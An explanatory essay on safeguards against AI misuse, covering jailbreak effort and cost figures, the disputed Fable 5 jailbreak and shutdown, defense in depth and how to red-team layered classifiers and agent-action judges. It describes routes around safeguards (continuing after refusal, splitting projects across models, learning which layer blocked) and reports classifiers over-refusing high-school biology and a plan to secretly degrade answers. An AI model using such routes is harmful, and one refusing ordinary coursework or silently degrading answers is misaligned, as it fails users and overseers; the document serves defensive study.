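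In the small, anonymous test, Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. With so few questions, the difference between the two subjects could be luck. But a classifier that could tell coursework from dangerous research would be unlikely to block every high-school question. Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 in computer security. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the test.

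Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing rival AI models. After a backlash, it made these interventions visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. A notice helps attackers learn what gets blocked, but without one, honest users can't report false alarms because they don't know about them, and the developer loses one of its best ways of finding them.

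### How complaints can lower protection

False alarms frustrate customers, even though they don't use up a classifier. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A provider that loses enough customers has a strong reason to loosen its safeguards, which would also help attackers. Frustrated honest users could therefore weaken the safeguards, even though a deliberate flood of requests probably could not.

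Anthropic faced pressure both to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards and to make them intervene less often. In June, after Amazon's report, it added a classifier that flagged more routine coding. In August, the company reported an update that cut biology interventions by about 85% in its own tests. By September, according to Axios, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

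False alarms can be reduced without missing more attacks. In the missile example, a sensor that better distinguished warheads from decoys cut the number of apparent warheads from 30 to 16 without missing any more real ones. Anthropic describes the biology update as an improvement of this kind. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts on which harmless uses to exclude from blocking, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked for ordinary users, and Anthropic plans to open them to researchers through trusted access.

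However, its announcement doesn't include a miss rate for the old classifier or the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from a looser threshold.

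## How much effort does it take to get past current safeguards, or around them?

Developers seldom publish miss rates for their safeguards, but they and outside testers do publish how many hours, queries or dollars it took to break them. These figures are the best available evidence of how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

### Ten minutes, or seven hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In two tests of biological misuse, on leading systems released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one. They counted an attack as successful if the model complied with a high share of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse.

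The later system took the experts about forty times as long to get past, but the work was different. Against the earlier system, they used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly measure how long copying takes. Against the later one, they had to develop a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop anything similar.

The time also depends heavily on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls hours of work a "pretty rough metric" and attributes most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

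AISI's data support that explanation. In a public competition to attack AI models, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

### How many queries does a weakness take?

Cunningham and colleagues measured effort in queries. They paid people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, using eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

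| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty program |

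The rate of vulnerabilities found fell by about half, from one in 53,000 queries to about one in 114,000. But the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older system, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Pooling the results from the two newer systems lowers that chance to about 8%, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments before testing the cascade.

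The zero in the last row covers only the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero therefore partly reflects who took part in the program.

The production system, which adds a probe, had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any version tested. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. If testers like these found such jailbreaks at random, once every 570 hours on average, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak would take people like them several hundred hours to find.

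The test is weaker evidence about a more determined attacker, because the 1,700 hours are a total for the whole group. If a jailbreak takes one person 300 hours of continuous work and no tester worked that long, the test could not have found it. The 27-hour average in the table has a different bias, because it covers only the searches that succeeded. Including the hours of people who found nothing would raise the average time per jailbreak.

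At these rates, finding a universal jailbreak would probably take more than the 5,000 attempts assumed in the earlier illustration. If an attacker found one high-risk vulnerability per 114,000 queries, and every query carried the same invented 5% risk of a ban, the attacker would lose about 5,700 accounts. The true number would probably be lower, because many queries in a real search would look harmless.

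Automation could reduce the human effort required. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Newer tests, and what they left out

Anthropic has since published several tests of Claude Fable 5 and its September 2026 successor, Fable 5.1. The tests cover cybersecurity, where a universal jailbreak has to unlock most or all offensive tasks. The first three tests in the table come from the Fable 5 system card, and the other two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

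| Tester and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks in part |
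| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |

Most of the bounty work that Anthropic cited at Fable 5's launch was therefore on a different model, Opus 4.8. Its safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's, but the probe was not identical. Participants also had no programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker may be able to do both.

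Anthropic's own automated attacker, which can go back and try again, completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying AISI's automated technique to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

AISI's results are the least favorable to Anthropic. Its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacks within hours, and two days later they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test and that its methods needed a lot of adaptation, so the times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

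However, they are close to what Anthropic expected. The company says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a modest target for a safeguard on its own, and it makes sense only if monitoring and repair take over afterward.

The results for Fable 5.1 are stronger, but they come from testers Anthropic hired. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the new model before its release. AISI had got further against Fable 5 than the bounty hunters did, so without its tests the new results are harder to compare with the old ones.

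OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one layer against a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to write a new jailbreak.

### The price in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds cost estimates to FAR.AI's test of Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Each is an estimate of what an attacker using the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, again defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

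Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak. An attacker would need about $24 for a jailbreak that worked for cyberattacks and $58 for one that worked in every domain tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would probably cost more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Prices therefore differ more than a hundredfold between models. But $14,000 is a lower limit because the search found no jailbreak, and the real price could be $15,000 or many times that. A skilled attacker might also pay less by searching more cleverly. FAR.AI notes that its prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools, not what one would sell for.

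AISI's hours, Anthropic's queries and FAR.AI's dollars can't be compared directly, because the testers had different skills and defined success differently. An attack that gets brief answers to 80% of questions would meet FAR.AI's standard for success but might not meet Anthropic's. The measurements do show that the best-defended systems now take much more effort to break than the worst-defended ones, and that an organized group could still manage it.

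### What happened with Fable 5 in June 2026?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The post also disclosed that AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak.

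Pliny the Liberator, whose disputed jailbreak followed soon afterward, said he got useful answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already public.

They also disagreed about what a jailbreak is. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. If so, he beat one layer, but nothing dangerous got through all of them. Anthropic also said a wider review of recent use, which outsiders could not check, had found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content.

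Amazon's finding led to the government order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order. The firm describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specific details of its concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over findings like this, the release of new models would essentially stop. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

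By June 30, Anthropic had tested other models and found that several weaker than Fable 5, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit in Amazon's report. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker no capability that other models didn't already provide.

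The public record of the government's reasoning is thin, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Caution still had some justification, because officials who learn of a bypass three days after a launch can't yet know how far it extends, and AISI's testers had already moved from single answers to partial attacks in about two days. But switching off a model used by hundreds of millions of people is a very disruptive way to find out. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

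### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a severity scale so that companies and governments could judge the next case by the same standard. The draft from Anthropic runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
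- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. However, if the jailbreak gets attackers no further than existing tools do, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

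The draft illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it means that when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less severe. Each developer could then truthfully say that jailbreaks of its own model made no difference, while the total amount of dangerous help available kept growing.

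### Is defense cheaper than attack?

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed tests that a missile defense should pass before the United States deployed it. The defense had to work, survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. Analysts call the last condition cost-effectiveness at the margin, or the Nitze criterion. A defense that fails this last test encourages an arms race that the attacker can win while spending less than the defender.

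Whether a defense passes the test depends on what the attacker adds and how the defense responds. As an illustration, suppose a warhead costs $20 million, an interceptor $10 million, and a perfect decoy $1 million. If the defense fires four interceptors at every warhead, it spends $40 million to counter each new one and fails. With shoot-look-shoot and a kill probability of 0.8, it fires an average of 1.6 interceptors per warhead, which cost $16 million, and it passes. But it would spend the same $16 million on each perfect decoy, so it would fail if the attacker added decoys instead.

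For AI safeguards, the simplest thing an attacker can add is another prompt. The defender has a large cost advantage here, because Anthropic's production classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running the model. Screening a dollar's worth of extra prompts therefore costs about a cent, and the attacker may even be paying the provider for those prompts.

The comparison changes when the attacker adds a jailbreak, because the attacker only has to find it once and can then reuse it with little effort. Ignoring the effort spent on the prompts themselves, the effort per use is the search effort divided by the number of uses before the developer fixes the weakness.

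| Search cost | 1 use | 50 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58, FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 | $58 | $1.16 | $0.06 |
| $1,050, for seven expert hours at an illustrative $150 | $1,050 | $21 | $1.05 |
| $14,000, FAR.AI's lower limit for the two strongest models | $14,000 | $280 | $14 |

A defender can raise the effort per use of a jailbreak by making it harder to find or by patching it after fewer uses. Doubling the effort needed to find it has the same effect as halving the number of uses before it is patched. A developer that spends almost everything on stronger classifiers and little on monitoring therefore neglects the second method. Sharing lowers the effort per use, because when 1,000 people each use a published jailbreak once, the effort of finding it is also spread over 1,000 uses.

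The defender's costs are harder to estimate. Fixing a jailbreak protects against everyone who has it, which favors the defender, but no provider seems to have published what a fix costs. Computing power is probably a smaller expense than staff. The classifiers behind the query figures became far cheaper to run as they improved, while Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. False alarms also burden honest users.

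The Nitze criterion also fits attackers on AI systems poorly. It was written for two governments with large budgets, each trying to outspend the other. Someone planning an extortion scheme cares whether the jailbreak costs less than the scheme is likely to earn, not how much Anthropic spends. A price of $14,000 would stop most curious people and many amateurs, but perhaps not a gang expecting a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars. A group that wants to kill people isn't seeking a profit, so only its resources and the risk of getting caught limit what it will pay.

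The defense passes the test for individual prompts, but nobody has enough data to say whether it passes for jailbreaks. The trend is also unclear. Defenders have made jailbreaks much harder to find, but Davies reports that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time, and thinks the problem is still far from solved.

### Going around the strongest safeguards

An attacker who can't afford to jailbreak one model can use another, so the price that matters is the lowest among the models capable of doing the job. If Grok 4.5 could do it, raising the price of a Fable 5 jailbreak from $14,000 to $140,000 would make no difference, because the attacker could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58.

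FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is right when the models are equally useful to the attacker, but often they aren't. FAR.AI's prices are for getting a model to answer, whether or not the answer is good enough to cause harm. Switching models also takes time, and each failed attempt with another provider gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

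Anthropic's tests of its own models suggest that the choice of model matters much more for some tasks than for others. Without the additional safeguards, Mythos 5 turned crashes in the Firefox browser into full working exploits in 221 of 250 trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 22. On a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, the two scored 84% and 78%. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore keep a great deal of exploit-writing ability from attackers, but very little of the ability to reproduce known flaws, which attackers can get from Opus 4.8.

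When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 takes over, so Fable 5's extra safeguards can only protect the capabilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

Attackers can also use several models together. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps, and Fable 5.1 had contributed only material that Anthropic's policy allows. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. If a future model's permitted answers provided what such a project lacked, safeguards that judge each request separately would have trouble stopping it.

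Within a single model, an attacker can look for less protected subjects. AISI found that coverage varies even within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker who rephrases a project might therefore need no special skill. Developers reasonably concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, but a model's reputation for strong biological safeguards is weak evidence of how it handles other harmful requests.

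### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, offer the easiest way around safeguards. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the models' trained refusals, and the attacker can switch off any classifier or monitor that comes with them. The developer has no account to ban and can't repair copies that other people already have. Most of the calculations for layered safeguards no longer apply, because the attacker decides which layers run.

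A developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has nothing to unlock. AISI describes early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method would be in practice.

The main protection is therefore that open-weight models are less capable. In December 2025, AISI cited outside data that put them four to eight months behind the best closed models, and said the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. The security company F5 (2026) reported in August that the gap was still narrowing but gave no figure in months. Both comparisons are general, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

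If the four-to-eight-month estimate applied to Fable 5, open-weight models would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. Making Fable 5's safeguards hold for ten years instead of one would then do little to keep its present abilities from attackers.

### Is a delay worth having?

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The time between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. People can use this time to apply the technology for good, strengthen rules and prepare society for eventual misuse.

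The buffer ends when an unprotected model catches up or a usable jailbreak spreads, whichever happens first. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model could exploit 1,000 serious software flaws and defenders can fix 100 a month. If attackers have to wait six months, they find 400 flaws left. If a jailbreak spreads after two months, they find 800. If defenders fix nothing, attackers find all 1,000 no matter how long they wait.

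Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start of this kind. It released Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams and infrastructure companies in April 2026, two months before it made Fable 5 generally available. This is better than delaying access for everyone, because defenders can use the new ability to find flaws while most attackers don't have it.

A delay may not achieve much, because a patient attacker can wait six months and then carry out the same attack. The delay may also be too short to be useful. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but developing a vaccine or building better disease surveillance can take years. While the safeguards are in place, they also keep useful abilities from many honest people, including defenders outside the trusted programs.

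Anthropic accepts part of this last objection. In its draft severity framework, it argues that when widely available models can already find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often. Developers can therefore loosen safeguards as the delay they were meant to provide runs out.

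The objection about patience is strongest for a single planned catastrophe and weakest for continuing crime. Delaying AI-assisted fraud by six months prevents six months of losses, even if the fraud begins afterward. Delaying a biological attack helps mainly if someone uses the time to make the attack harder, catch the attacker or prepare a response, though the attacker might also lose interest or the means to carry it out.

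A delay of a few months is probably worth a good deal in cybersecurity if defenders get early access and use it. In biology, its value depends much more on what governments do with the time, and four to eight months is short for most of what they would need to do. Each new frontier model starts another delay, so the newest abilities could remain protected for as long as the gap lasts. But even if the gap stays constant, unprotected models reach the same abilities a few months later, and after that no provider can take those abilities back.

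## How should layers be chosen and tested?

A developer can't do much about the weakest model on the market, but it can choose the layers around its own model. The usual advice is to use several layers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single insight will make AI safe, so developers need defense in depth, with work both before and after a model's release.

The leading developers have written this approach into their policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties the company's reports on its safeguards to a "principle of defense in depth". In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its work on severe risks, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the latest version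 of a similar policy. For an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) described improving a set of safeguards while building a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers, special access for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It asks developers for a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around their measures for long. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but says it can't make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

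### The argument over defense in depth

Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they failed under exactly the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to argue that the value of defense in depth depends on how much the failures overlap.

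Researchers studied seven techniques for making AI systems themselves behave well. They listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or several AI systems colluding, and judged which techniques each condition would defeat. They did not study filters against misuse, but their method would work for those too.

The techniques that are cheapest to use have nearly the same weaknesses. All five conditions that defeat training on human feedback also defeat training on AI feedback and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Two other techniques share far fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers adjust a model's internal activity directly. Only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique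 that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often on its own.

These are judgments, not measurements, and some are shaky. For example, a technique called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text, but the summary table lists it as prone to neither. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't give a value for φ, because a shared weakness means only that two techniques each have some chance of failing in the same conditions.

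OscarD (2025) raises a different objection in the forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*. OscarD accepts that even a weak layer can delay an attacker or sound an alarm, but argues that an intelligent attacker can study every layer and aim at its weakest point. A capable enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state's hackers, so the defender would do better to build one very secure layer. More layers also make a system harder to analyze and give attackers more to exploit.

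A commenter named zeshen replied that safety engineers assume even an excellent barrier can fail, so they add another rather than choosing between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that limited resources force the choice anyway. OscarD is right about researchers' time, but much less so about a layer like Anthropic's probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the attacker can beat the layers one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that two independent layers each let through one attempt in 100. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep using the trick that beat the first layer while working on the second, needs about 100 attempts for each layer, or 200 in total. An attacker who learns only that the attempt failed has to beat both layers at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts. A third layer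 adds another 100 attempts in the first case and multiplies the total by 100 in the second.

OscarD's argument is therefore strong when a stack reveals which layer stopped each attempt, but much weaker when it doesn't. McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component blocked a request and testing the stack with attacks designed to beat several layers.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog review, makes the separate criticism that even good layers may not be enough for the most dangerous models. It disputes OpenAI's view that ordinary layered safeguards will handle threats at the framework's "High" level and probably even at its "Critical" level.

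### Where different blind spots come from

Two layers that read the same text in the same way tend to miss the same attacks. A developer can make them differ by giving them different information or a different method. The developer can also look for checks outside the AI system.

| Difference | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer reads the whole exchange, not just the prompt or the answer | 50% more computing than separate classifiers in Anthropic's test | About half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, though the gap could be luck |
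| One layer reads the model's internal activity | Little computing, but the developer has to train a probe for each model | Anthropic's probe improved on a classifier alone; Karne's probes mostly did not |
| One layer reviews the account's history | Delay, and more stored data about users | Providers have caught organized networks this way, but publish no miss rates |
| One layer follows fixed rules and another uses judgment | Someone has to write and update the rules | Yang found little overlap, but without an attacker trying to evade the rules |
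| One check is outside the AI system | Another organization has to run it | A jailbreak has no direct effect on the check |

Extra information can greatly improve a judge's decisions. Yang had a DeepSeek model judge 87 harmful commands, mostly for cloud services, with and without a short, human-written description of each. The judge failed to stop seven commands without the descriptions and none with them. But the descriptions often named the threat, and a real attacker wouldn't supply one. A developer would have to get such information from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

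Account history is a promising basis for a layer because the attacker can't easily rewrite it. But the attacker can spread a project over many accounts, so the layer depends on the provider's ability to link them.

Fixed rules are easy to inspect and take little compute, but they catch only the patterns somebody thought to include. Yang tested only two sets of text-matching rules and several general chat models. A permission system, which limits what an agent can do however the command is worded, might fail in different cases from both.

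DNA synthesis screening is an example of a check outside the AI system. Some biological projects need made-to-order DNA, and a company that makes it can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards won't get past this check. Both can still fail against the same attacker, because someone skilled enough to beat one may be better than average at beating the other. Testing the chatbot can't measure how often the screen would miss an order from someone who has already got past the chatbot's safeguards, which is the rate that matters. Screening also doesn't protect against cyberattacks, or against weapons projects that don't need to order DNA.

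Clymer and colleagues treat measures of this kind separately from an AI developer's own safeguards. These measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds, or the harm if it does, but they don't make the model harder to jailbreak.

### What would a new layer add?

A developer considering a new layer should collect attacks that get past the present stack and count how many the new layer would stop. If the layer stops a share s of them,

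new leakage = old leakage × (1 − s)

The formula doesn't include the new layer's overall miss rate, which counts many attacks that the stack already blocks.

Yang applied this test to the layers that review an AI agent's actions. If an escalation to a human counts as a miss, three Claude judges all missed the same 32 of 560 harmful actions. The table shows how many of the 32 each possible addition would have caught.

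| Addition | Its own miss rate | Caught, of the 32 | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 28 | 4 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge | 9.8% | 13 | 19 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 30 |

When each was tested alone, GPT-5.5 missed fewer actions than the rule layer, so a developer comparing miss rates would have chosen it. But the rule layer would have caught more than twice as many of the actions that mattered. The difference is too large to explain by chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the share caught are about 71% to 96% for the rule layer and 24% to 59% for GPT-5.5.

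The extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth on actions that the designers had not used when writing the rules. But nearly all of this gain came from the cloud-service collection, where all four judges had already caught every action that the extra rules newly caught.

The extra rules may still be useful despite this result, because the original rule layer left only four of the 32 actions for them to catch. If they could catch half of all such actions, they would still miss all four about 6% of the time. A developer would need many more examples to tell whether the rules help, but a good stack lets few such actions through. Bug bounties, red-teaming and offline monitoring are the natural places to find more. The examples also need to be varied.

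The developer should also run the new layer on harmless requests that the stack currently allows and count how many it refuses. The developer can then compare the new layer with simply making an existing layer stricter until it causes the same number of extra refusals. Karne's best pair of monitors barely passed that comparison.

A collection of past attacks can mislead in two ways. A new layer will probably contribute less than s, because attackers will adapt to it once it is running. An old layer may still be worth keeping even if it catches nothing that the others miss, because attackers may have stopped using a technique that it blocks and could go back to that technique once the layer is gone.

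### Attacking the assembled stack

Developers can choose layers by counting how many additional attacks each one catches. To measure how well the finished stack works, testers have to attack all of it at once, because layers can interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal. AISI has published principles for such tests and a template of questions for developers to answer.

AISI reported in November 2026 that the way evaluators select attacks can make monitors look more reliable than they are. The safest approach is to let testers change their methods as they learn. Clymer and colleagues would let them reword or split up a request, tackle requests in any order, search for jailbreaks online, use other AI models and spend a cash budget. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker could learn.

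Testers also need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying professional testers a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and dropping those who do much worse than the other testers. The testers should own no shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a profitable release. Anthropic's plans for models that can automate research include a goal for its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programs combined.

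In Clymer and colleagues' design, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer an unprotected model would give. Testers don't know the correct answers in advance, but they can submit attempts every few minutes and see the score. The feedback makes their job easier than a real novice's, because nobody tells a novice that a recipe is wrong. The test therefore makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is the safer direction for an error.

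Testing bans at the same time as the other layers would waste the testers' effort, because they would keep losing accounts. Clymer and colleagues would leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add the time needed to replace it. A second team would estimate that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

Testing should produce a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against time spent, rather than a single success rate. Developers should publish false refusals alongside the curves, both for ordinary traffic and for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because otherwise a stack that refuses everything will look perfect.

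A good result may also no longer hold after the developer changes something. Yang ran the same tests on several versions of Claude Sonnet, this time counting escalations as caught.

| Version and test | Misses, of 560 harmful actions | False alarms, of 379 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Sonnet 4.6, older results | 38 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, retested | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |

The newer model missed far more harmful actions than the older one. Even the results for Sonnet 4.6 differ greatly, apparently because the judge received its tasks differently, although the older records are incomplete. Upgrading a judge, or just changing how it receives instructions, can therefore invalidate a threshold that the developer set carefully.

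Developers may not always know that a model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. For 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each response showed the switch. The contrast between rules and judges held through all these changes, so overlap may be a more stable property of a stack than the miss rates of its layers, though a developer still needs to know both.

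### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

If a test finds that an attacker needs 100 extra days to get the answers for a weapons project, someone still has to decide whether that delay is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and researchers have begun exploring ways to turn such results into estimates of the remaining risk, including the combined effect of safeguards.

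A safety case is one way to organize the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defense ministry's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use. The simplest kind argues that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Once a model is that capable, the developer has to argue that the safeguards work.

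AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a detailed example of the second kind, which Clymer and colleagues wrote for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than some agreed amount of expected harm. It considers novices working alone, with little experience and less than $30,000, and estimates

annual risk = a × D × average of p(T)

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, and D is the expected harm from each success. T is how long an attacker keeps trying, which varies by attacker, and p(T) is the chance that an attacker who tries that long succeeds.

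Safeguards enter the calculation through p. If an attacker needs r answers and an unprotected model would supply Q a day, the project takes r / Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time needed to get those r answers past them. The developer reads E(r) off the testers' curves. The attacker then needs r / Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

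As an illustration, suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt, that 5% of those who persist long enough succeed, and that each success kills 1,000 people. (All of these numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues use smooth curves instead of a single finishing time.)

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 4% | 40 |
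| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 30% | 300 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 200 | 10% | 100 |

The unprotected assistant adds 260 expected deaths a year, and the protected one adds 60. Whether 60 is acceptable depends on the limit set beforehand. If someone finds a universal jailbreak that cuts the extra 100 days to one, the protected assistant will add nearly 260 expected deaths a year too.

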